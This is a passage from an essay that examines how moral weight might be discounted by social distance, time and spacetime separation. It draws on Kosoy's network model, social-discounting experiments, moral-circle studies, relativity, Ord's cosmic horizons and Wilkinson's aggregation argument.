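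If welfare is bounded, the model avoids what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. With a total weight of 2, any number of people with a welfare of 0.1 add at most 0.2 to Alice's total, while Alice alone adds 10 if her welfare is 10. She avoids the conclusion because she gives most of the population very little weight, so her ranking doesn't settle which population is better.

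### What happens when Alice changes her friends

The objections to Kosoy's model below are worked out from its formulas and are not published criticisms.

Suppose Bob is miserable, with a welfare of −10, and he and Alice have no friends in common. While they chat every week, he contributes −0.5 to her total. After ten weeks of silence, he contributes about −0.002. If she spends that time getting to know a stranger with a welfare of 10, who was four steps away and is now one step away, she gains almost another 0.5. Her total has risen by about 1, but nobody is happier. Driving the man in pain 3,000 km away raises the same problem, but people find it much easier to drop a friend than to move someone that far.

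Alice has some reason to keep Bob, because she may know other people only through him, and dropping him would make them more distant too. In the example with ten new people per step and λ at 0.05, everyone she can reach only through Bob has a combined weight of 0.05, the same as his. If they all had a welfare of 10, she would gain nothing by dropping him. But this makes her reason to keep Bob depend on those people's welfare.

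Alice could avoid the problem by fixing everyone's weight according to their social distance from her today. Bob's misery would then have the same weight even if she stopped seeing him. But her future grandchildren have not interacted with anyone yet, so no chain of interactions connects her to them today, which makes their distance infinite and their weight zero.

If the weights instead keep changing, as in Kosoy's formula, Alice's concern collapses after she dies. She has no new interactions, and every chain from her to the living starts with one of her own fading ties. A daughter at distance 0.1 when Alice died would be at distance 24 a year later, with a weight below 10⁻³¹, so Alice would have almost no reason to write a will. A value of α closer to 1 would slow the collapse but not prevent it.

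### Someone connected to nobody

Suppose a man has lived alone on an island since infancy and nobody knows he exists. No chain leads from Alice to him, so his weight is zero, however much he suffers. A castaway who once had friends has almost no weight either. If he was at distance 1 when he last saw anyone, ten years ago, his distance is now about 6 × 10²³. Kosoy suggests that thinking about someone might count as an interaction. The castaway would then keep some weight as long as his family remembered him, and the first man would gain some once anyone in Alice's network learned of him and thought about him.

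This is a reasonable description of human motives, since nobody can feel for a person they have never heard of, and Kosoy presents the model as a simplified description of what people actually want. It is much less attractive as a moral standard. A sailor who found the man on the island would surely think the man's suffering had mattered all along. The model would also give the least weight to the loneliest people, who often need help most, and it would give each person a different standard, centred on herself.

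Bob's case is a problem even for the description. Some people do avoid miserable friends, but few of them believe that doing so makes the world better.

### Moral mountains

A simpler scheme, "moral mountains", leaves out the network and assigns exchange rates directly. It puts the people one cares about most at the summit and strangers on the plain below. The top tier might hold people whose welfare one values at a fifth of one's own or more, the second tier people down to a thirtieth, and the third people down to a thousandth. One imagined person, Near-and-Dear Nick, has a crowded summit but cares almost nothing about the great many people on his plain. Another, Longtermist Lauren, has few people near the top but a low fourth tier that stretches almost forever.

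Exchange rates avoid some of the problems with Kosoy's model. Lauren can give a small weight to a castaway or a grandchild who isn't born yet, because neither needs a connection to her. But exchange rates don't explain where the weights come from, so they can't predict how Nick will feel about a friend he hasn't seen for ten years.

The scheme's author tentatively suggested measuring altruism by adding up a person's weights. If Nick gives 20 people a weight of a half, his sum is 10. If Lauren gives eight billion people a weight of a millionth, hers is 8,000. She would count as 800 times as altruistic as Nick, although she might not do even a small favour for any of those people.

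Readers published several objections. One reader argued that the scheme leaves out reciprocity, since people who help their friends often get help in return. The author replied that this belongs in the calculation of how much the helper gives up. That is correct in principle, but it means an observer can't infer Nick's weights from his behaviour. He may give his brother a whole weekend partly because he will want help with his own move next month. The same reader doubted that such weights measure altruism at all, and the author agreed that "altruistic" might be the wrong word.

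### Experiments on social discounting

Psychologists have tried to measure how generosity falls with social distance. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin reported in *Social Discounting* (2006) that the amount of money people would forgo to give someone else $75 declined as a hyperbolic function of how distant they felt from that person. In experiments of this kind, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a dearest friend or relative at number 1 to a mere acquaintance at number 100. They then choose between, say, $65 for themselves and $75 for number 10, and the experimenter varies the smaller sum until they switch. The usual formula for the switching point is

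*v* = *V*/(1 + *kN*)

where *N* is the person's place on the list, *V* is the value at distance zero and *k* measures how steeply generosity falls. In a 2008 study by Rachlin and Jones, *k* was 0.05. With *V* at $75, this means giving up $50 for number 10, $37.50 for number 20 and $12.50 for number 100.

Giving away hypothetical money costs nothing, so *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* (Locey, Jones and Rachlin, 2011) tested the formula with real money. Forty students brought the postal addresses of five people on their lists. For half of the students, the experimenter drew one choice at random and posted a money order of up to $30 to whoever was due to receive it. The fitted *k* was 0.065 with real money and 0.052 with hypothetical money. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 20 students in each group, the study could have detected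 only a large difference.

Stegall, Collette and colleagues (2019) compared how well several formulas fit hypothetical choices by 40 students in Texas, in *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*. The table gives the median amounts that three of the fitted formulas predict. AIC measures fit, with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better.

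| Formula | Fitted values | *N* = 1 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 100 | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, *V*e^(−*kN*) | *V* = 60.8, *k* = 0.025 | $59 | $47 | $5 | 49.9 |
| Hyperbolic, *V*/(1 + *kN*) | *V* = 67.2, *k* = 0.055 | $64 | $43 | $10 | 39.9 |
| Hyperbolic with a power, *V*/(1 + *kN*^*s*) | *V* = 79.1, *k* = 0.188, *s* = 0.70 | $67 | $41 | $14 | 32.8 |

The exponential formula did worst, but this doesn't refute Kosoy's exponential discount, which applies to distance through a network rather than place on a list. If about 10^*d* people are within distance *d* of Alice, the *N*th closest person is about log₁₀ *N* steps away, so an exponential discount over steps becomes a power law over places on the list. Weight falls as *N*^(−1.3) with λ at 0.05 and as *N*^(−0.7) with λ at 0.2.

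The best-fitting formula in the table also falls roughly as *N*^(−0.7) at large *N*, which matches the version of Kosoy's model with an infinite total. The plain hyperbola falls as 1/*N*, exactly at the threshold, and its total is infinite too. If people's concern for distant strangers followed either curve, its sum over an infinite population would diverge.

However, no participant ranked anyone beyond number 100, and the formulas diverge soon after that. When both are extended to all eight billion people, the plain hyperbola gives humanity a total weight of about 360, and the other curve gives about 16,000.

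Kosoy's model also fits badly at the other end of the list. Since no distance is below zero, nobody can have more weight than Alice herself. But Locey and colleagues note that many participants in earlier experiments preferred $75 for number 1 or 2 on the list to $75 for themselves. Some may have expected to share the money, but that explanation is less plausible for pain. In *Social discounting of pain*, participants chose between pain for themselves and pain for someone else, and each option was the more severe one equally often. They spared themselves in only 40% of choices when the other person was the closest to them, in 50% when that person was number 5, and in 57% when it was number 45.

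The model also omits kinship, except as a source of interactions. Locey and colleagues cite earlier work in which people discounted more steeply for non-relatives than for relatives. In *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, Chinese students were more generous than French students to close family members, but the two groups were similarly generous to people outside the family.

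### How general is the pattern?

Most of this evidence comes from students. In *Generalizability is not optional*, Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) reviewed 43 groups of participants in earlier studies and found that 40 consisted of Americans, university students or both. They then ran a modified version of the experiment with 40 American students, 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 people in rural Indonesia. Each participant ranked 20 people outside their household, and the stakes ranged from half a day's wage to a full day's. The Bangladeshi villagers chose between amounts of rice instead of money.

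The American students shared much less with people lower on their lists. In Bangladesh and Indonesia, social distance had no detectable effect once the researchers controlled for need and kinship. People in all three places tended to share less with recipients who were better off than they were.

Many of the villagers chose inconsistently, keeping a smaller sum for themselves after giving up a larger one to the same person. But they were about as generous as the villagers who chose consistently, and Tiokhin and colleagues conclude that problems of method alone can't explain the result. The study left out household members and provides little evidence about complete strangers, so it doesn't show that Bangladeshi villagers are impartial. It does suggest that the smooth curve from number 1 to number 20 is not a general feature of human concern.

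Discounting also varies among people within a country. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, gave the usual task to 217 people who had done something unusually altruistic and to a comparison group of 58 others. Kidney donors, liver donors and humanitarian aid workers all discounted less steeply than the comparison group. For people who had given a kidney to a stranger, *k* was roughly a quarter of the ordinary value. Heroic rescuers and bone marrow donors did not differ clearly from the comparison group. People high in psychopathy discount more steeply than others, according to *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*. The task therefore seems to measure something that affects real decisions. However, the donors took it after donating, and the experience may have changed them.

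### Moral circles

Other psychologists ask people directly how much moral concern they have for various beings. Early studies treated a being as either inside or outside the moral circle. *Moral expansiveness short form* explains that the Moral Expansiveness Scale measures degrees of concern instead. Participants place each of 30 targets, such as a close friend, a dolphin and a coral reef, in one of four zones. According to *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, a target scores 3 in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 at the fringes and 0 outside the moral boundary, and the researchers add up the scores.

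Very different answers can produce the same sum. Someone who puts ten targets in the inner circle and excludes the other twenty scores 30, and so does someone who puts all thirty at the fringes. The zones also combine social distance with differences in kind and with moral disapproval. In the four Chinese studies reported in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, participants placed family and close friends at the centre, foreigners at the fringes and murderers outside, presumably because of disapproval rather than distance.

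Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) note that many people place distant future generations at the edge of their moral circles or beyond it. The 15 studies in *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* found that future generations received less concern than even present-day groups that received little. This fits the suggestion that people who seem to discount for time give future people less weight partly because they are strangers. But foreigners one will never meet are strangers too, so social distance may not fully explain the lower concern for future generations.

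People who care more about the future don't seem to care less about the present. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports six studies, with 4,032 participants, that compared longtermists with the general population. The studies identified longtermists by their answers to a questionnaire about the future. Longtermists gave more moral regard to future generations, but also to present generations, outgroups and nature, and they identified more with their own communities. However, participants could express high regard for one group without lowering their regard for another. Money and time are limited, so a longtermist who gives $1,000 to prevent a future disaster can't give the same $1,000 to a local hospice.

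### The heat maps

*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 131 Americans saw 16 concentric rings, with immediate family in the first, fellow citizens in the seventh, all mammals in the tenth, inert things such as rocks in the fifteenth and everything that exists in the last. Participants clicked on the ring that best represented the extent of their moral circle. Heat maps of the clicks, which became much better known than the experiment's results, were hottest in the outer rings for liberals and further in for conservatives.

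A participant who clicked on the ring for mammals was marking how far her concern reached, not where it was strongest. Many people misread the maps as showing that liberals care more about animals, or even rocks, than about their own families. The caption probably encouraged this mistake by describing the maps as "indicating highest moral allocation".

In a separate task, the same participants divided 100 "moral units" among the rings. Conservatives did give a larger share to human beings (*r* = 0.32), while the most liberal participants divided their units more equally between humans and everything else. But with only 100 units, giving some to mammals leaves fewer for one's children, so Waytz and colleagues ran another study in which 263 people could hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatism again correlated with giving a larger share to humans, but more weakly (*r* = 0.14), and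 total generosity was unrelated to politics.

The result for totals is weak evidence because participants' totals ranged from 10 units to 10⁵³, and a few enormous answers could hide almost any difference. A smaller share can also be a larger amount. A liberal who gives 100 units to her family and 100 to animals gives her family a smaller share, but more units, than a conservative who gives his family 50 and animals none.

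In another of their studies, over 3,000 people answered direct questions about their love for family and friends. Conservatives reported slightly more love for family and liberals slightly more for friends, with correlations of 0.065 in each direction. Politics therefore accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in either.

### Telescopic altruism

The heat maps became evidence in an argument about "telescopic altruism", the supposed tendency of some people to care about distant strangers at the expense of those close to them. A telescopic altruist's weight function would rise with distance. Scott Alexander argues in *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism* (2026) that hardly anyone is like this. Critics wonder why someone protests about 50,000 deaths in Gaza and not about her own neighbours' problems. Alexander replies that she would presumably be at least as angry if an army killed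 50,000 of her neighbours. A fair comparison must change only who suffers the harm. On this view, the real disagreement is over whether to value a neighbour a thousand or a million times as much as a distant stranger.

Alexander instead proposes "correlated altruism", the idea that people who are kind to distant groups also tend to be kind to those near them, because all compassion has the same source. As evidence, he points out that American liberals tend to support both foreign aid and free school lunches, and he cites statistics on family life in liberal and conservative states.

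Hoffman, in *Telescopes Need Good Lenses*, objects that such statistics are weak evidence of who is kinder. A state may have a low divorce rate only because couples there live together and separate without marrying, and recorded child abuse depends on how well agencies detect and report it. These are fair criticisms, and school lunches reflect political belief as much as compassion. The studies of longtermists and kidney donors are better evidence for Alexander's view because they compare individuals. But the longtermists only reported their own attitudes, and the donors' task compared friends with acquaintances and didn't include people on other continents.

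Hoffman's main argument is that it is harder to know whether help works when the people being helped are distant. Neighbours who trade with each other and depend on each other's good opinion soon find out whether their help is any use. Someone who knows of distant people only through the news and large institutions gets no such correction, and may support a policy for years without learning that it does harm. Hoffman therefore thinks that duties not to harm people apply at any distance, but that a duty to help requires knowing enough to tell what would help.

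This is a reason to discount for ignorance, using social distance as a proxy, so it doesn't apply when we know how our help affects a socially distant person. For example, someone who gives a kidney to a stranger may never learn the recipient's name, but the surgeons can tell her whether the kidney is working.

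## Reply delay, light cones and relativity

The discounts so far don't account for relative motion. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, observers who move relative to each other measure different distances and delays between the same two events, however carefully they measure, and sometimes disagree about which came first. A moral weight that depends on distance or delay may therefore depend on how fast someone is moving.

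### Why observers disagree about "now"

Everyone measures the same speed for light in empty space, about 300,000 km a second, however fast they are moving. Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a spaceship. The passengers find that the light reaches the front and rear walls at the same moment, because both walls are equally far from the lamp. A woman on a space station watches the ship fly past. For her, the rear wall is moving towards the light and the front wall away from it, so the light reaches the rear wall first. Neither she nor the passengers are wrong, since no experiment can show which of them is at rest.

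Observers in relative motion also disagree about how much time passes and how far apart things are. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.25 light years away. A ship flying there at 80% of the speed of light takes 5.3 years by clocks on Earth but 3.2 years by its own clock, and its crew measure the distance as 2.55 light years.

The disagreement about which events are happening now grows with distance. Two observers with a relative speed *v* along the line to a place at distance *d* disagree by roughly *vd*/*c*² about what time it is there, where *c* is the speed of light. Passengers in an airliner and people on the ground disagree by less than a ten-millionth of a second about the time on the far side of the Earth. But someone walking towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, disagrees with someone standing still by about four days about the time there.

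All observers agree about which events can affect which others. Light from a flash spreads out in a sphere whose radius is one light year after one year and two light years after two. On a graph with time running upwards and space sideways, the growing sphere traces out a cone, called the flash's future light cone. The past light cone of a place and time contains everything from which a signal could have arrived there. Beard and Kaczmarek call a person's past light cone her "region of moral dependency", because only people inside it can have done anything for her. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only if each lies outside the other's light cones, so that neither could have affected the other.

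### Time discounting at different speeds

The Earth circles the Sun at about 30 km a second and reverses direction every six months. Each reversal shifts which moment in Andromeda counts as the present by about 400 years. If someone discounted welfare at 1.5% a year, by her own measurement of time, the weight she gave any event in Andromeda would rise and fall by a factor of several hundred every year.

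Suppose Anna and Christoph pass each other in the middle of a huge square, each flying at half the speed of light. Anna is heading for Elsa on one edge and Christoph for Sven on a neighbouring edge, each one light year away. Only one of them can take the single carrot in the middle, which Elsa and Sven would enjoy equally. By clocks at rest in the square, either delivery would take two years. But Anna calculates that she would reach Elsa in 1.73 years and that Christoph would reach Sven in 2.31, while Christoph calculates 2.31 years for her and 1.73 for himself. If earlier welfare has more weight, each concludes that they should be the one to take the carrot.

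Some people infer that time discounting is incompatible with moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false for everyone. They argue that with discounting, "Anna should take the carrot" would be true for Anna and false for Christoph, even though they agree about the physics and the ethics.

A non-consequentialist, who thinks that duties don't all derive from the value of outcomes, can resist this inference. If Elsa were Anna's sister and Sven were Christoph's brother, Anna and Christoph might each be right to try to take the carrot. Their aims would conflict, but nobody would have to call the same claim both true and false. A time discounter could likewise say that everyone has an agent-relative duty to give priority to what is sooner by her own measurement. Anna and Christoph could then agree about what that duty required of each of them.

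The reply removes the contradiction, but speed is a strange basis for a special duty. If Anna turned and flew alongside Christoph, her duty would change to match his, whereas Elsa would still be her sister whichever way she flew. It is also unclear how the duty would extend to the whole universe. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, spacetime is curved, and no observer's time measurements extend across all of it as simply as Anna's do at constant velocity.

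Lloyd mentions the objection from relativity but postpones it, although it affects his defence of time discounting. His argument that distance doesn't weaken the duty to save lives covers only people who need rescuing at the same moment, and two rescues that are simultaneous for everyone on the ground may happen at different times for a fast-moving rescuer. Her direction of travel would then determine which person she had a stronger duty to save.

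A discounter could instead choose one standard of rest for everybody. *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism*, a forum post, argues that utilitarianism leads to paradox if all observers moving at constant velocity have equally valid points of view. It also points out that observations can't rule out a single true state of rest, since relativity's predictions would be the same. The natural candidate is the state in which the radiation left over from the Big Bang looks equally warm in every direction. Clocks at rest in this sense give the universe a common date, measured in years since the Big Bang.

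A discount based on that date would be agent-neutral with respect to speed, and less arbitrary than one based on distance from Greenwich. But cosmologists use the date because it simplifies their equations, which is no reason to think it affects how much anyone's pain matters.

### The returning astronauts

In 2007, Tyler Cowen used a space travel example to make a different objection to time discounting. Suppose a crew leaves Earth at almost the speed of light and returns millions of years later, having hardly aged. Cowen asks whether we should deny them enough fuel for a safe landing because the landing is so far in the future. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, one person's minor inconvenience today would outweigh the deaths of the whole crew in a million years. If we wouldn't abandon the astronauts, Cowen asks, how do they differ from anyone else who will be alive then?

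One possible answer is that we can be fairly sure the fuel will help the astronauts, while we have little idea how to help anyone else so far in the future. This may be a good reason to buy the fuel, but it concerns certainty rather than time. Another answer is that the astronauts are our contemporaries and we sent them. That would give us a special duty to them, as Mogensen's partiality to kin might, but the duty would come from our relationship with them rather than the date of the landing. Someone who discounts purely for time still has to treat the landing as almost worthless.

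She could avoid this by using the astronauts' own clocks. If they land in ten years by those clocks, their welfare has a weight of 0.86 at a discount rate of 1.5% a year. But this works only for people who already exist. A child who will be born in a million years has no clock that started today, so the discounter needs another rule for the child. That rule would have to explain why the child counts for almost nothing while an astronaut who lands at the time and place of the child's birth counts for nearly as much as we do.

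### Discounting by proper time

Physicists have a measure of separation on which all observers agree. The proper time between two events is the time that a clock would record if it travelled from one to the other at a constant velocity. For an event at time *t* from now and distance *d*, it is

τ = √(*t*² − *d*²/*c*²)

Observers may disagree about *t* and *d*, but the differences cancel out in τ. Someone who discounted moral weight by τ instead of *t* would therefore not have to revise her weights when she changed speed.

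Because of the minus sign, distance in space cancels delay. Polaris is about 440 light years away. For an event there 440 years from now, *t* and *d*/*c* are equal, so the proper time is zero and the event has full weight. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, a person on Earth in 440 years would have a weight of about 1/700. Every other event on the edge of the future light cone also has full weight, however remote it is. Proper-time discounting is therefore best known as a joke about people who discount the future, in which they would have to give priority to aliens on the edge of the light cone and perhaps send starships at almost the speed of light to rescue them.

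The formula also gives no usable answer outside the light cone, where τ² is negative. The discounter would need a separate rule for events there, such as ignoring them because nobody here can affect them.

It also does not end all disagreement, because observers in different places may still differ. Observers in the same place agree whatever their speeds. Anna and Christoph would now agree, because both deliveries are √3 ≈ 1.73 years of proper time from the point where the two of them pass each other. But suppose Elsa and Sven choose at that moment, by clocks at rest in the square. Elsa is two years of proper time from her own carrot and only 1.41 from Sven's, because Sven's is farther away in space. She would want Sven to have the carrot, and he would want her to have it.

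The astronauts would be no better off either. Their launch and landing happen at the same place on Earth, so the proper time between these events is the millions of years that pass there. The crew age less because they take a different path through spacetime.

### Discounting by reply delay

A discount could instead depend on how long a sender would have to wait for an answer. This is a constructed example and not a proposal from the literature, where Lloyd's comparison of light cones is the nearest relative. Suppose she sends a message now and times it to arrive just as an event happens, at time *t* from now and distance *d*. The reply travels back at the speed of light and takes *d*/*c*. The reply delay is therefore

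*D* = *t* + *d*/*c*

The reply delay *D* depends on both time and distance. For an event ten years from now, it is ten years if the event is next door and 14.25 years if it is at Proxima Centauri. If moral weight falls exponentially with reply delay, it is e^(−*kD*) for some rate *k*. The message can't travel faster than light, so *t* must be at least *d*/*c*, and the shortest possible reply delay for a place at distance *d* is 2*d*/*c*.

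| Place | Shortest reply delay | Weight at 1.5% a year | Weight if it halves every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth (over the surface) | 0.13 seconds | 1 | 0.91 |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 1 | 0.17 |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | 1 | Below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 0.88 | Below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years | About 10⁻³²⁰⁰⁰ | Below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

Reply delay can support a discount between stars, but not between continents. At 1.5% a year, everyone on Earth has practically the same weight. Weight would have to halve every second to give someone on the far side of the Earth even 9% less, and then a neighbour's welfare one minute from now would count for about a billionth of a billionth of its present weight. Because the same rate applies to distance and time, the woman in Leeds can't noticeably discount people in Malawi without ceasing to care about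 the rest of her own day.

Compared with proper time, reply delay at least treats distance in the expected way. The next table uses a discount of 1.5% a year.

| Event | Weight by ordinary delay | By proper time | By reply delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth in 440 years | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| At Polaris in 440 years | 0.0014 | 1 | 0.000002 |
| At Polaris in 500 years | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.0000008 |

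The sender can also measure the delay with a single clock, by noting the time when she sends the message and when the reply arrives. Observers moving past her may disagree about how far the message travelled and when it arrived, but they all agree on what her clock showed.

This agreement holds for only one sender at a time. If Anna stops when she reaches Elsa, her delivery has a reply delay of 1.73 years on her clock, while she would have to wait 3.15 years to hear that Sven had received the carrot. Christoph's delays are the reverse, so they still disagree about who should take it. A sender can also change a delay by travelling. Suppose one of two sisters stays on Earth and waits 8.5 years for a reply from Proxima Centauri. The other flies off at 80% of the speed of light, turns round and gets home just as the reply arrives, when only 5.1 years have passed for her. Someone at Proxima would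 have had a weight of 0.88 for the first sister and 0.93 for the second, only because the second travelled.

### Why would a reply matter?

A reply might matter because it makes cooperation possible. Gilster and Cooper (2020), in *SETI and Altruism*, discuss whether an alien civilisation would have any motive to send us messages. Cooper considers reciprocal altruism, in which each side helps the other expecting something in return. A message between stars could take centuries or millennia to arrive and might never be heard or answered, so reciprocal altruism gives a civilisation little reason to transmit.

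On this view, reply delay is a proxy for the chance of getting something in return. It is a poor proxy on Earth, where a donor can exchange messages with a destitute child in less than a second and still expect nothing back. A lack of reciprocity is also a much better explanation of why someone might be unwilling to help than of why the other person's suffering would matter less.

The dead are a harder case. They can't receive or acknowledge a message, so their weight would have to be zero. (The formula would otherwise give past events a negative delay and a weight above 1.) In most decisions this makes no difference, since nobody can change what happened to them. But Lloyd notes that some philosophers think destroying an artist's work after she dies can make her life go worse. If they are right, her interest in her work would lose all its weight when she dies and can no longer protect it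 herself.

The rule would also have to specify who sends the reply. A baby or a dog can't acknowledge a message, and neither can a man who dies as it reaches him. Their suffering would count only if a bystander or a machine could reply for them. If the clock stopped when the sender died, nobody born after her death would have any weight for her, so she would need a clock that outlasted her.

Anyone who ties moral weight to reply delay must also choose whether to assume that messages travel at the speed of light or by whatever means people actually have. The Space Review recounts that messages once travelled at the pace of a runner, and that sailors later waited months for one to cross an ocean. Suppose that moral weight halved with every month of reply delay, and that a colony was three months away by sea, so a reply took six months. People at home would then give the colonists a weight of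 1/64. A telegraph cable would make the colonists about 64 times as important, even if it changed nothing else about their lives. A government could also reduce a prisoner's moral weight by taking away his phone, because his replies would then take longer.

Measuring the delay at the speed of light avoids this, because no invention can shorten it. But the delay then no longer depends on whether people can actually contact each other. A hermit on a remote island would have almost the same weight as a neighbour, even though nobody could write to him.

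### Places that can never answer

Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, some places are close enough for a signal to reach but too far away for a reply ever to get back. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far a signal sent today could travel. He uses comoving distance, which measures space on a grid that stretches as the universe expands. Distant galaxies stay at nearly the same points on the grid, and today one light year on the grid equals an ordinary light year.

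As the grid stretches, light crosses less of it each year. Let *a*(*t*) be the size of the grid at time *t*, with its size today set to 1. The total comoving distance that light sent now can ever cover is

*R* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), from now to the infinite future

If the expansion keeps accelerating as the standard model predicts, this total is finite. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light years. Even light could never reach a galaxy beyond that distance.

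A message to a galaxy at comoving distance *x* uses up *x* of this total, and the reply uses up another *x*. The reply can therefore arrive only if 2*x* is less than *R*:

*x* < *R*/2 ≈ 8.25 billion light years

The answerable region has half the radius of the reachable one, and so an eighth of its volume. This ratio doesn't depend on the details of the expansion, as long as *R* is finite. Ord estimates that the reachable region contains about 20 billion galaxies and the answerable one about 2 billion. A rule that gave no weight to beings who could never answer would therefore exclude roughly seven eighths of the galaxies we could still affect.

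Ord's figure relies on measurements from 2015. With the Planck satellite team's 2018 values (a Hubble constant of 67.4 km/s per megaparsec, and 31.5% of the universe's energy in matter), the same integral gives 16.7 billion light years for the reachable radius and 8.3 billion for the answerable one. Both calculations assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density, but Ord warns that this is not settled. If the acceleration stopped for good, neither region would necessarily have an edge.

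Both regions are shrinking on the comoving grid. Ord estimates that about three galaxies leave the reachable region every year. The answerable region has a quarter of the surface area and its radius shrinks half as fast, so it loses roughly one galaxy every two or three years. When a galaxy left the answerable region, its inhabitants would lose any chance of having moral weight, although a ship could still reach them and nothing would have happened to them.

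Ord points out that explorers could travel beyond the halfway point, but neither they nor their signals could ever get home. Suppose a crew left Earth to settle a galaxy 10 billion light years away. They would leave the sphere of concern partway through the journey, and the people who sent them would have no reason to care whether life in the settlement was wonderful or terrible.

With exponential discounting, the boundary makes little difference. The reply delay grows without limit as a galaxy gets closer to the boundary, so the galaxy's weight is already almost zero. A floor on moral weight would create a sharp drop at the boundary. If everyone who could answer had a weight of at least 1/500, the limit Mogensen suggests for our descendants, a civilisation just inside the boundary would have that weight and an identical one just outside would have none. The defender could extend the floor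 to everyone, but then the ability to reply would no longer determine who was inside the sphere.

### Wilkinson's moving planet

Duties may reasonably differ from one agent to another, but it is harder to accept that the value of an outcome depends on how fast the person judging it is moving. Wilkinson argues in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that theories of value sensitive to remoteness in time have this defect. His main target is expansionism, which compares infinite worlds by adding up welfare outwards from a starting point, but he notes that the objection also applies to pure time discounting.

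His example is a planet called Erid, whose civilisation will last forever. Its people are born at regular intervals and all have equally happy lives. A visiting spacecraft would slightly disturb the planet's motion but would not make anyone's life better or worse. It seems obvious that visiting Erid and passing it by lead to equally good outcomes.

A time discounter can't say this. Suppose she discounts at 1.5% a year, and a life worth 1 unit begins on Erid each year by the planet's own clock. If the planet is at rest relative to her, the lives have a total weighted value of about 67. If it is moving at 80% of the speed of light, each of its years takes 1.67 of hers, so the lives come later and their total is only about 40. An observer moving along with the planet would get 67 for the moving planet and 40 for the one at rest. A real spacecraft would change the planet's speed by far less,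 but any change would make the observers disagree.

Wilkinson considers treating each observer's verdict as correct for her own speed. He rejects this because an agent could then make a worse outcome better merely by speeding up. He also considers calling one outcome better only if observers at all speeds agree. But they disagree even about Erid, so the theory could not compare the two outcomes.

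Another suggestion, which Wilkinson attributes to Cian Dorr, replaces distances with double light cones. A double light cone contains every place and time that a signal from a chosen earlier point could reach and from which a signal could reach a chosen later point. All observers agree on what it contains, but they have no good way to agree on the two points. Reply delay has the same weakness. The events with a reply delay of less than ten years fill the double light cone between the sender now and the sender ten years from now. Another sender who passes her at high speed will be somewhere else in ten years, so his region will be different.

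Wilkinson's own solution uses proper time, along with a matching measure of distance for events outside the light cone. Each life on the moving planet then pairs with one on the stationary planet, because both are equally far from the point where the planets' paths diverge. The two outcomes are therefore equal, as they should be. But the set of events within one year of proper time extends forever along the edge of the light cone, so it may contain infinitely many lives. If one option sent an endless series of happy lives along the edge to the left and another sent them to the right, both sums would be infinite at the first step and could not be compared.

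Wilkinson avoids this by measuring from a point in the agent's past. Each region is still infinite, but only a finite part lies inside the agent's future light cone, and her options can differ only in that part. As long as a finite volume can hold only a finite amount of welfare, every sum of differences is finite. One outcome is better than another if it moves ahead and stays ahead when measured from at least one starting point, and doesn't fall behind and stay behind when measured from any other. Wilkinson expects a version of this to work in most realistic curved spacetimes, though probably not in exotic ones where a path can loop back into its own past.

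This repair doesn't help someone who wants to discount. Wilkinson uses position only to decide the order in which to add up welfare, and he counts every life in full. He doesn't have to pick a single starting point, since he asks only whether any of them give different results. A discounter does have to pick one, because it determines everyone's weight. If she measured proper time from a year ago instead of from now, the event at Polaris in 440 years would be almost 30 years away instead of zero, and at 1.5% a year it would lose about a third of its weight.

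## Limiting the sphere to what we can affect

A sphere of concern that ends at the future light cone at least has a natural edge, because nothing anyone does here and now can affect what lies beyond it. Beings beyond that edge can still have full moral weight, even though they are irrelevant to every choice we face.

Suppose a galaxy beyond our reach contains a trillion people in constant pain, with a total welfare of −5 trillion. The woman in Leeds can still add 50 units of welfare in Malawi or 10 on her street. Malawi is better by 40 units whether she counts the distant galaxy in full or leaves it out. In general, let *R*(*a*) be the welfare within her reach if she does *a*, and let *U* be the welfare beyond it. The difference in total value between two acts is

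*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*) = [*R*(*a*) + *U*] − [*R*(*b*) + *U*] = *R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)

and *U* cancels out. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a theory separable if it allows an agent to ignore everyone who will exist with the same welfare whatever she does. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, is separable.

Someone who simply adds up welfare therefore has no practical reason to give unreachable beings zero weight. Doing so would change none of her choices, but she would have to believe that the trillion people's pain isn't bad. She would have to believe the same about the pain of the victims of the Second World War, whom nobody can affect now either.

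The cancellation fails if *U* is infinite, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Every act then seems to leave the world's total unchanged, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis. Even someone who only adds up welfare therefore has a reason to limit the sphere.

### Bostrom's causal approach

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) examines a causal approach, on which an agent should maximise the value of the changes she causes rather than the value of the whole world. He imagines an endless line of people whose welfare alternates between 1 and −1. The agent can raise one person from 1 to 2 or leave everyone as they are. The line's total welfare is undefined in either case, but helping adds 1 unit of welfare, so on this approach she should help.

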